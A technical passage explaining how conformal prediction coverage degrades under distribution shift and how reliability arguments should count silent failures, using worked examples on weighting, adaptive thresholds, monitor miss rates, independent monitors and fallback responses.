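With *n* cases and an error target *α*, the threshold is the ⌈(1 − *α*)(*n* + 1)⌉-th smallest score, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For *n* = 999 and *α* = 0.1, that is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.93, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 1 − 0.93 = 0.07. For the earlier probabilities of 0.844 for "cat", 0.114 for "dog" and 0.042 for "fox", the set is "cat" and "dog".

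The proof is short. Add the new case to the 999 old ones and imagine ranking all 1,000 by the score of their correct answer. The cases are exchangeable if every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new case is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, leaving ties aside. Its score is at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is 900 or lower, so

$$P(\text{the set contains the right answer}) = P(\text{rank} \le 900) = \frac{900}{1000} = 0.9$$

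The argument doesn't require an accurate or calibrated model. A poor model only produces larger sets. The only condition on the data is exchangeability, which makes the new case's rank equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000.

The 90% coverage is an average over possible sets of calibration cases as well as over new cases. With 999 calibration cases, the coverage of the resulting threshold has a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so a developer would usually get between 88% and 92%.

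### The guarantee after a shift

If new cases come from a different source, a new case is no longer equally likely to have each rank. Coverage is then the share of new cases whose correct answer scores at or below the old threshold.

In the day and night example, suppose the correct answer scores below the 0.93 threshold in 95% of daytime photographs but only 45% of night ones. When a tenth of the photographs are taken at night, coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 90%. When half are, it falls to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 70%, and the sets omit the correct answer in 300 of 1,000 cases instead of 100. The threshold and the form of the sets stay the same, so an operator who sees no labels would still read them as 90% reliable.

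Larger prediction sets could serve as a warning, but the sets grow only if the model becomes less certain. If it gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.97, no other answer can reach the 0.07 needed to enter the set. The set then contains only the wrong answer, so a confident silent failure produces a set of one, just as an easy case does.

### Weighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani and colleagues extended the guarantee to covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Each old score counts in proportion to the density ratio described above, and the threshold is the smallest score at which the counted share reaches 90%. The share of case *i* is

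$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x_{n+1})}$$

where $x_{n+1}$ is the new input. Because the new case's own score is unknown, its share counts as an infinitely high score.

In the example, weighting makes night photographs count for half the total, so the threshold rises. If it rises to 0.99, and 98% of daytime scores and 82% of night scores are below that, coverage is 90% again.

The guarantee requires the correct answer for each input to stay the same and the developer to know the density ratio. It also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of input that can occur after the shift could also have occurred before it (*JAWS*, 2022). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the same strategy to label shift, using a ratio that compares how common each answer is before and after the shift.

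If the ratio is right, the method at least fails visibly on very unusual inputs. In the example, the old weights add up to about 1,000. A new photograph with a weight above 111 would have more than 10% of the total weight, so the old scores together could not reach 90%. The threshold would be infinite and the set would contain every possible answer. Such a set is useless as a prediction, but the operator can see from it that the model can't help.

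In practice, developers estimate the ratio from unlabelled inputs, and errors in the estimate affect coverage. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which makes coverage more variable, according to *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024). With an effective size of 360 instead of about 1,000, the standard deviation in the example would be about 1.6 points instead of 0.9.

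### How much coverage a drift can cost

Barber and colleagues studied what happens when the data are not exchangeable and the developer doesn't know the ratio. In *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), they choose the weights in advance, for example by giving recent cases more weight, and put a limit on the lost coverage. The limit, which *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) also sets out, is a weighted sum with one term for each old case:

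$$\text{coverage} \ge (1 - \alpha) - (v_1 D_1 + \dots + v_n D_n), \qquad v_i = \frac{w_i}{1 + w_1 + \dots + w_n}$$

Here $v_i$ is old case *i*'s share of the total weight, where the new case has weight 1. $D_i$ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the full sequence, with the old cases followed by the new one, and its distribution after case *i* and the new case are swapped. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. For exchangeable data, swapping two cases doesn't change the distribution, so every $D_i$ is 0 and the ordinary guarantee holds.

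Suppose a clinic has 999 labelled scans and changed its scanner before the last 200. The distance is 0 for those 200, and we assume it is 0.3 for each of the 799 older scans. With equal weights, the possible loss is 799/1,000 × 0.3 = 24 points, which lowers the guarantee from 90% to 66%. If each scan instead gets 1% less weight than the one after it, the older scans have only 13% of the total weight and the guarantee rises to 86%, but the effective sample size falls to about 200.

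This bound applies to any shift, but the clinic can't calculate it without knowing the distances, which depend on the correct answers as well as the images. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who uses the method implicitly assumes the weighted sum is small. If the scanner changed this morning, all 999 labelled scans predate the change, and no set of weights would help much.

### Adjusting the threshold as answers arrive

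Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), makes no assumption about the shift. It needs to learn the right answer after each prediction. If the last set missed the right answer, the next one is larger. If it contained the right answer, the next one is slightly smaller. The method does this by changing the error target it uses to set the threshold:

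$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - m_t)$$

Here *α* is the developer's target, $\alpha_t$ is the working target at step *t*, and $m_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. With *α* = 0.10 and a step size *γ* of 0.01, a working target of 0.100 falls to 0.091 after a miss or rises to 0.101 after a success, so it takes nine successes to offset one miss.

Adding up the updates over *T* steps gives

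$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t = \alpha + \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

The working target can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1, because the set contains every answer and can't miss when the target is 0 or below, and is empty and always misses when the target is 1 or above. The last term therefore shrinks as *T* grows. In this example, the average miss rate is within 1 point of 10% after 10,000 cases, however the data changed, but the proof allows a difference of 9 points after 1,000.

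In the day and night example, the working target would have to fall from 10% to about 3.6% to restore 90% coverage. If the miss rate changes steadily as the target falls, that would take roughly 100 labelled cases. A website that records users' clicks within seconds could adjust in minutes. A clinic that waits three months for each biopsy result would keep missing 30% of the right answers during that time.

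*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the ordinary one because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data. A system could satisfy it with exactly 90% coverage by giving every possible answer in nine cases out of ten and an empty set in the tenth, which would tell the user nothing about any case.

### Coverage on the case at hand

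A patient wants to know whether the prediction set for her own scan contains the right diagnosis, and an average over other patients may not help her. In the photograph example, weighting restored 90% coverage overall, but coverage was 98% by day and 82% at night. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a model has memorised 90% of the cases it will meet and fails on all the others. Its prediction sets can reach 90% coverage by containing the right answer for every memorised case and for none of the new ones.

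Ideally, coverage would be 90% for every possible input. Zhou and colleagues note that this is generally impossible with limited data without strong assumptions or trivially large prediction sets. Researchers therefore aim for 90% coverage within groups of inputs.

Wang and colleagues do this for subpopulation shift, in which known groups of cases become more or less common by unknown amounts. A second classifier estimates the probability $\hat\lambda_k$ that a new input belongs to each group *k*. The threshold is the smallest *q* for which

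$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat\lambda_k\,\frac{m_k(q)}{n_k + 1} \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $n_k$ is the number of calibration cases in group *k* and $m_k(q)$ is how many of them score at most *q*. If the second classifier is certain that a photograph was taken at night, the threshold depends on the night scores alone. Night photographs then get 90% coverage even if they are suddenly the majority.

The simplest proof assumes that this second classifier is the best possible one. Wang and colleagues also prove the guarantee under a weaker assumption, that the classifier's probabilities are calibrated within every possible mixture of the groups. A version that averages its estimates over a batch of new cases only needs the average to match the true proportions. They consider this last condition easy to satisfy, partly because other researchers found that well-trained models often come close to the stronger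 calibration property without extra correction.

However, all the proofs assume that new cases come from the known groups. An underwater photograph would belong to neither the day nor the night group, but the second classifier would still have to divide its probability between them. Wang and colleagues also propose a version for developers who don't know the groups, which gives more weight to calibration cases with features similar to the new one. They tested this version in experiments but did not prove a guarantee for it.

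Zhou and colleagues group inputs by how likely the original model is to be wrong. They take a small labelled sample from the shifted data and split it in two. They train an audit model on one half to predict whether the original model's answer is right, and calculate the conformal threshold on the other. Because the threshold is calculated on shifted data, average coverage holds again without any assumption about how the shift arose.

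One version of the method uses the audit model's predictions to correct the original model's probabilities, so that prediction sets grow where the original model is likely to fail. Another version guarantees coverage separately for cases the audit model rates as reliable and for those it rates as unreliable. The guarantee for cases that really are unreliable gets weaker as the audit model puts more cases in the wrong group.

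### Costs in labels, computing and abstentions

The main costs of these methods are labels from the shifted data and extra computing.

| Method | Labels from the new data | Other requirements | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling with unrelated images | None | Unrelated images, about a tenth as many as the ordinary ones | One number to fit |
| Ensemble of whole networks | None | None | A full network for each member |
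| Density-aware calibration | None | Access to the model's features | About 9 ms for a batch of 300 in Beemelmanns and colleagues' tests |
| Weighted conformal prediction | None | Unlabelled new inputs | A classifier that separates new inputs from old |
| Wang and colleagues' main method | None | Old cases labelled by group | A classifier for the groups |
| Adaptive conformal inference | One per case | Answers soon after each prediction | Almost none |
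| New conformal threshold | About 100 or more per shift | A shift that has settled | Almost none |

Beemelmanns and colleagues cut the computing time from 9 milliseconds to 0.6 by using a simpler density model. The camera model's error on corrupted scenes rose only from 7.2% to 7.4%.

Every conformal method that restores coverage on harder data also produces larger sets. When the threshold in the photograph example rises from 0.93 to 0.99, the minimum probability for including an answer falls from 0.07 to 0.01. The set for the earlier animal photograph then contains all three options, "cat", "dog" and "fox". If a system acts only on sets with a single answer and sends the rest to a person, that person has more cases to review. For example, the system would have automatically accepted a prediction with probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 before the change, but would now send it for review.

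Setting a new threshold on labelled cases from the shifted data is the most dependable of these repairs, because the original proof then applies again. A 10% error target requires at least nine cases, but with only nine the threshold would be the highest score, and coverage would vary widely. With 99 cases, coverage would usually be between 84% and 96%, and with 999 between 88% and 92%. The new guarantee lasts until the data shift again, when the clinic would have to collect another sample.

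## How should a reliability argument account for silent failures?

A reliability argument uses evidence to show that a system will fail no more often than its users can tolerate. If the system includes a learned model, the argument must count any model errors that the rest of the system doesn't catch. The usual calculation multiplies the model's error rate by the share of errors that its monitor misses. The result is too low if a distribution shift raises both figures.

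### Failures missing from the logs

Engineers often summarise reliability as the mean time between failures (MTBF). *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) applies this measure to AI systems and demonstrates its framework on status data from providers such as OpenAI. Status data can show when a service was down, but not when it responded on time with a wrong answer.

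*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in services that run language models, argues that silent failures rarely appear in issue trackers or reliability metrics because most organisations have no way to detect them. A mean time between failures (MTBF) calculated from those records would mostly measure crashes and outages.

### The rate of undetected failure

Suppose a model gets 2% of its inputs wrong and its monitor misses 20% of those errors. The rate of undetected failure is 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.4%. This calculation is correct as long as both figures describe the conditions of use. If conditions vary, engineers have to do it for each condition *c* and add up the results:

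$$P(\text{undetected failure}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{error} \mid c)\,P(\text{missed} \mid \text{error}, c)$$

The following invented figures apply the formula to 100,000 inputs, 2% of which come from shifted conditions.

| | Ordinary conditions | Shifted conditions | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 98,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Model's error rate | 2% | 40% | 2.76% |
| Errors | 1,960 | 800 | 2,760 |
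| Share of errors the monitor misses | 20% | 70% | 34.5% |
| Undetected failures | 392 | 560 | 952 |

Undetected failures make up 0.95% of all inputs, and 59% of them come from the shifted 2%. An analyst who had tested the monitor only in ordinary conditions would apply the 20% miss rate found there to all 2,760 errors. The resulting estimate would be 552 undetected failures (0.55% of inputs), which is 400 too few.

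Using the monitor's average miss rate over all inputs would not fix this. That average is 0.98 × 20% + 0.02 × 70% = 21%, and 21% of 2.76% is only 0.58%. The rest of the 0.95% is the covariance between the two rates, which measures how far they rise and fall together. If *e* and *m* are the error rate and miss rate in the conditions of a randomly chosen input, then

$$E[em] = E[e]\,E[m] + \text{Cov}(e, m) = 0.58\% + 0.37\% = 0.95\%$$

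There is good reason to expect a positive covariance between the model's error rate and the miss rate of a monitor that relies on the model's own confidence. In Jaeger and colleagues' tests on unseen subtypes, for example, errors became more common and confidence became worse at ranking them. The covariance would be zero if the shift left the monitor's miss rate unchanged.

An overall rate also does not show how failures cluster in time. The 952 failures average one per 105 inputs. But if all the shifted inputs arrived in one foggy week, there would be one undetected failure per 250 inputs before the fog and one per 3.6 inputs during it. If the shift became permanent, the rate would stay at 28%, 70 times the 0.4% rate in ordinary conditions. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), computer scientist Thomas Dietterich says that machine-learning researchers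 have generally focused on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

The share of shifted inputs is often the least certain figure in the calculation. If that share is *q*, the overall rate is 0.4% + 27.6% × *q*. The rate would rise from 0.95% to about 3.2% if a tenth of the inputs were shifted instead of a fiftieth. A reliability argument should therefore state the rate for each condition as well as the total, so that readers can see how the total changes if the assumed mix is wrong.

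### Targets near one in a billion

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) compares the accuracy of learned components with the failure rates that safety engineers aim for. The study covers physical systems such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid. It reports that the best accuracy on ImageNet at the end of 2024 was 97.0%, an error rate of 3%, while a common target for safety-critical systems is one error in a billion (10⁻⁹). The National Academies call this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

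The two figures are not directly comparable, because the study does not say whether the target is per hour, per journey or per decision, and many classification errors cause no accident. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) points out that errors differ in how dangerous they are, and mentions a car that fails to detect a pedestrian on the pavement. But these differences are unlikely to close so large a gap. If both figures applied to single decisions, a 3% error rate would be 30 million times the target, so a monitor could miss at most one error in 30 million to meet the target.

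Testing alone could not show that a system met such a target either. Showing a risk below 5% took 59 correct answers in a row, and by the same formula, showing a risk below 10⁻⁹ would take about three billion trials without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only for the mix of conditions in the trials.

The study concludes that engineers must design systems that meet the target even though their learned components can't. It suggests adding fault detection, or sensors such as radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) that can work when camera-based recognition fails. It also suggests using components that output a reliable uncertainty estimate for each input, but this depends on calibration, which distribution shift tends to damage.

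The National Academies also recommend dividing a system's intended use into scenarios and setting a separate accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where errors would do more harm. A self-driving car's scenarios might include turning right across a pedestrian crossing and joining a motorway. This would supply the separate error rates used in the formula above and stop good results in common scenarios from hiding bad ones in rare scenarios. The National Academies do not treat external safeguards as a substitute for better models, since they also call for learned components that keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their intended use.

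### Declaring where the system may operate

An operating domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For example, a car's automated driving system might be limited to motorways in daylight and good weather. A domain detector checks whether those conditions hold and prevents the system from operating if they don't. The car could use satellite positioning to check that it is on a motorway and a camera to check for fog.

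In the invented example, suppose a domain detector rejected 90% of the shifted inputs and 1% of the ordinary ones. If it rejected errors at the same rate as other inputs within each group, undetected failures would fall from 952 to about 444. It would also reject 2,780 inputs in total, 980 of them ordinary. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* proposes judging a monitor by these same quantities: the safety it adds, the danger that remains and the availability lost.

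A detector that flags when a system has left its domain may share the model's weaknesses. The National Academies warn that a detector that relies on machine learning will make its own errors. To train one, engineers need examples of all the ways the system could leave its domain, and they can't know before deployment whether their examples cover the departures that will occur.

An unfamiliar object can also appear inside the declared domain. On a sunny motorway, the car might meet a kind of vehicle absent from its training data. The study therefore recommends a separate novelty detector for each learned component. But such a detector can miss a new object if the network never learned to represent what makes it different, which Su and colleagues suspected had happened with unseen subtypes. The National Academies note that more varied training data can help but cannot guarantee that the network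 will represent every relevant difference.

### Checks that do not use the model's confidence

Some monitors can identify an unacceptable output without judging how certain the model was. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that such a monitor is feasible only if engineers can define limits that are safe, useful, and easier to verify than the model. For example, a program can calculate whether a robot arm's planned path enters a forbidden zone. The calculation does not depend on how the model chose the path, but it does depend on correct measurements of the arm's position.

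*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) applies this idea to language-model agents that request data from other programs. A program may ignore part of a request and still report success. To detect this, the system sends two extra queries and checks that the counts add up. If *N*(*A*) is the number of records that match the earlier conditions, and *C* is the last condition, then

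$$N(A \text{ and } C) + N(A \text{ and not } C) = N(A)$$

Suppose a shop has 1,000 orders, 300 of them from March. A correct program returns 300 for March and 700 for the other months, which add up to 1,000. A program that ignores the month returns 1,000 both times, and the total of 2,000 exposes the error. But the check can't detect that the agent misunderstood the task. If the agent asked about March when the user wanted May, the counts would still add up.

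Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor for a simulated car that detected pedestrians with YOLOv4, a neural network that finds objects in camera images. The monitor's only rule was that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead must be detected with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the processor time that the network needed.

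The researchers ran 100 ordinary driving scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The network failed silently in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures, or 93.5%. In one, low sun blinded the camera and the network stopped detecting a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor caught this failure because a pedestrian it had been tracking had disappeared. It raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs, which puts the true false-alarm rate below 3.6% with 95% confidence.

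The 93.5% detection rate is weaker evidence than it looks. With only 31 failures, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang describe a failure as an output that breaks the monitor's own rule, which makes a high detection rate likely. They also tested only one network in one simulator.

The two failures the rule missed are the most relevant to confident errors. In both, the network confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule did not cover these errors because it applied only to objects classified as pedestrians and relied on detection confidence and consistency. In one of the failures it did catch, a pedestrian was partly hidden by a mailbox and detection confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6, which another part of the system could already have used as a warning.

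Yang and Wang propose a rule that a real pedestrian must never receive the label "statue". A simulator can enforce this because it stores each pedestrian's location. A car on the road would need another source of information, such as a different kind of sensor.

### Sensors that fail for different reasons

A second monitor helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. The table adds a second monitor to the invented example, so an error goes undetected only if both monitors miss it.

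| Monitoring | Undetected, ordinary | Undetected, shifted | Total per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 392 | 560 | 952 |
| A second with the same miss rates, missing the same errors | 392 | 560 | 952 |
| A second with the same miss rates, missing errors independently within each condition | 78 | 392 | 470 |
| A second that misses 20% in both conditions, independently of the first | 78 | 112 | 190 |

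A second monitor that always misses the same errors as the first adds nothing. If its misses are independent of the first monitor's within each condition, it halves the total number of silent failures, but its own miss rate still rises to 70% under shift. The largest gain comes from a monitor that the shift does not affect.

A second camera might guard against a broken lens but not against fog. Radar measures something different, so it may still detect an obstacle that fog hides from both cameras. But if engineers feed the radar and camera data into one learned model, that model could misread the combined data and cancel the benefit of adding radar.

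If the same people choose the training data and the test data, they may leave the same conditions out of both, so the tests can miss failures in those conditions. The National Academies therefore recommend that a separate team set its own data requirements and collect its own test data.

### What happens after an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the system can respond safely. Yang and Wang describe three kinds of response. A fail-safe system moves to a state of minimal risk, as when a car makes a controlled stop. A fail-operational system switches to a backup, preferably a simpler controller that does not use machine learning. A fail-degraded system continues more cautiously, for example by driving more slowly and leaving more distance to the car ahead.

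The backup needs its own term in the calculation:

$$\text{unhandled failures} = \text{undetected errors} + \text{detected errors} \times P(\text{backup fails})$$

In the original example, the monitor detects 1,568 errors in ordinary conditions and 240 in shifted ones. If the backup failed 1% of the time, it would add about 18 failures to the 952. But suppose the shift is a snowstorm and the backup is to brake. If braking failed half the time on snow and 1% of the time otherwise, it would add about 136. Engineers therefore have to test the backup in the conditions likely to trigger it.

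False alarms are risky too, since a car that brakes suddenly on a clear motorway may cause a crash. A milder response can reduce this risk. If a car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies suggest that it slow down and move closer, where its vision system may recognise the object. This works when the system reports its uncertainty, but confidently mistaking a pedestrian for a statue wouldn't trigger the slowdown.

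### Labelling a sample after release

The rates in the formula have to be estimated from labelled cases, but a purely random sample gives imprecise estimates for rare conditions. In the invented example, 1,000 randomly chosen inputs would include only about 20 shifted ones, so an estimate of their 28% undetected-failure rate would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

Labelling 500 inputs from each condition instead would reduce this standard error to about 2 points. Analysts could then weight the two estimates by 98% and 2% to get an overall estimate about as precise as before. However, they can draw extra cases only from shifts they can already recognise, so they still need to label some randomly chosen cases from all those accepted to find other shifts.

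For some systems, the correct answer is available soon after a prediction. The National Academies note that a self-driving car predicts where other cars and pedestrians will go and can observe where they went within seconds, so engineers can correct such predictions during use. In the same study, they warn that extra safeguards may not fully make up for a model's declining performance or its failure to detect when it is outside its domain.

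Sampling also has to continue after engineers fix the failures they know about. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) recorded at least 28 silent failures across 22 incidents in a language-model agent system in everyday use. It counted a failure as silent if some part of the system contained a sign of the error but no person received it in a usable form. As defences accumulated, new cases kept appearing at a roughly constant rate and took new forms each time. The study covered only one system, but it shows why a list of repaired faults is poor evidence that few remain.

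### Safe systems with unreliable parts

Safety engineers can reply that a system can be safe without a reliable model. *Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on machine learning in production, recommends treating every learned model as an unreliable component and designing the system to limit the harm from its mistakes. It borrows the example of a gas tank from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas at a set pressure can make even a thin-walled tank safe.

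A pressure relief valve still opens when the vessel's walls are weak, because it responds to the pressure itself. A monitor that reads only a classifier's confidence can miss a failure, because the same unfamiliar input can cause both the wrong answer and the high confidence. The textbook recommends independent systems to detect mistakes, and describes redundancy as protection against random mistakes, especially in hardware. Running an identical copy of a classifier does not protect against its errors, because the copy repeats them.

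Independence between monitors' misses is essential when the target rate of undetected failure is very low. Suppose the target is one in a billion, a model has an error rate of 3%, and each monitor misses 20% of errors. If all the misses were independent, 11 monitors would meet the target, because 0.03 × 0.20¹¹ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. But if every monitor missed the same 1% of errors, adding more monitors of the same kind could never bring the rate below 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.03%. That is 300,000 times the target.

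The same problem affects arguments based on safety standards. Yang and Wang propose pairing a learned component with a simpler, verified monitor to satisfy ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles. Their argument relies on diagnostic coverage, the share of failures that the monitor detects. Proving that the monitor enforces its rule does not establish this share, as the statue errors show. Engineers also need evidence that the rule covers the model's dangerous errors and that the monitor still detects them under the shifts that cause them.
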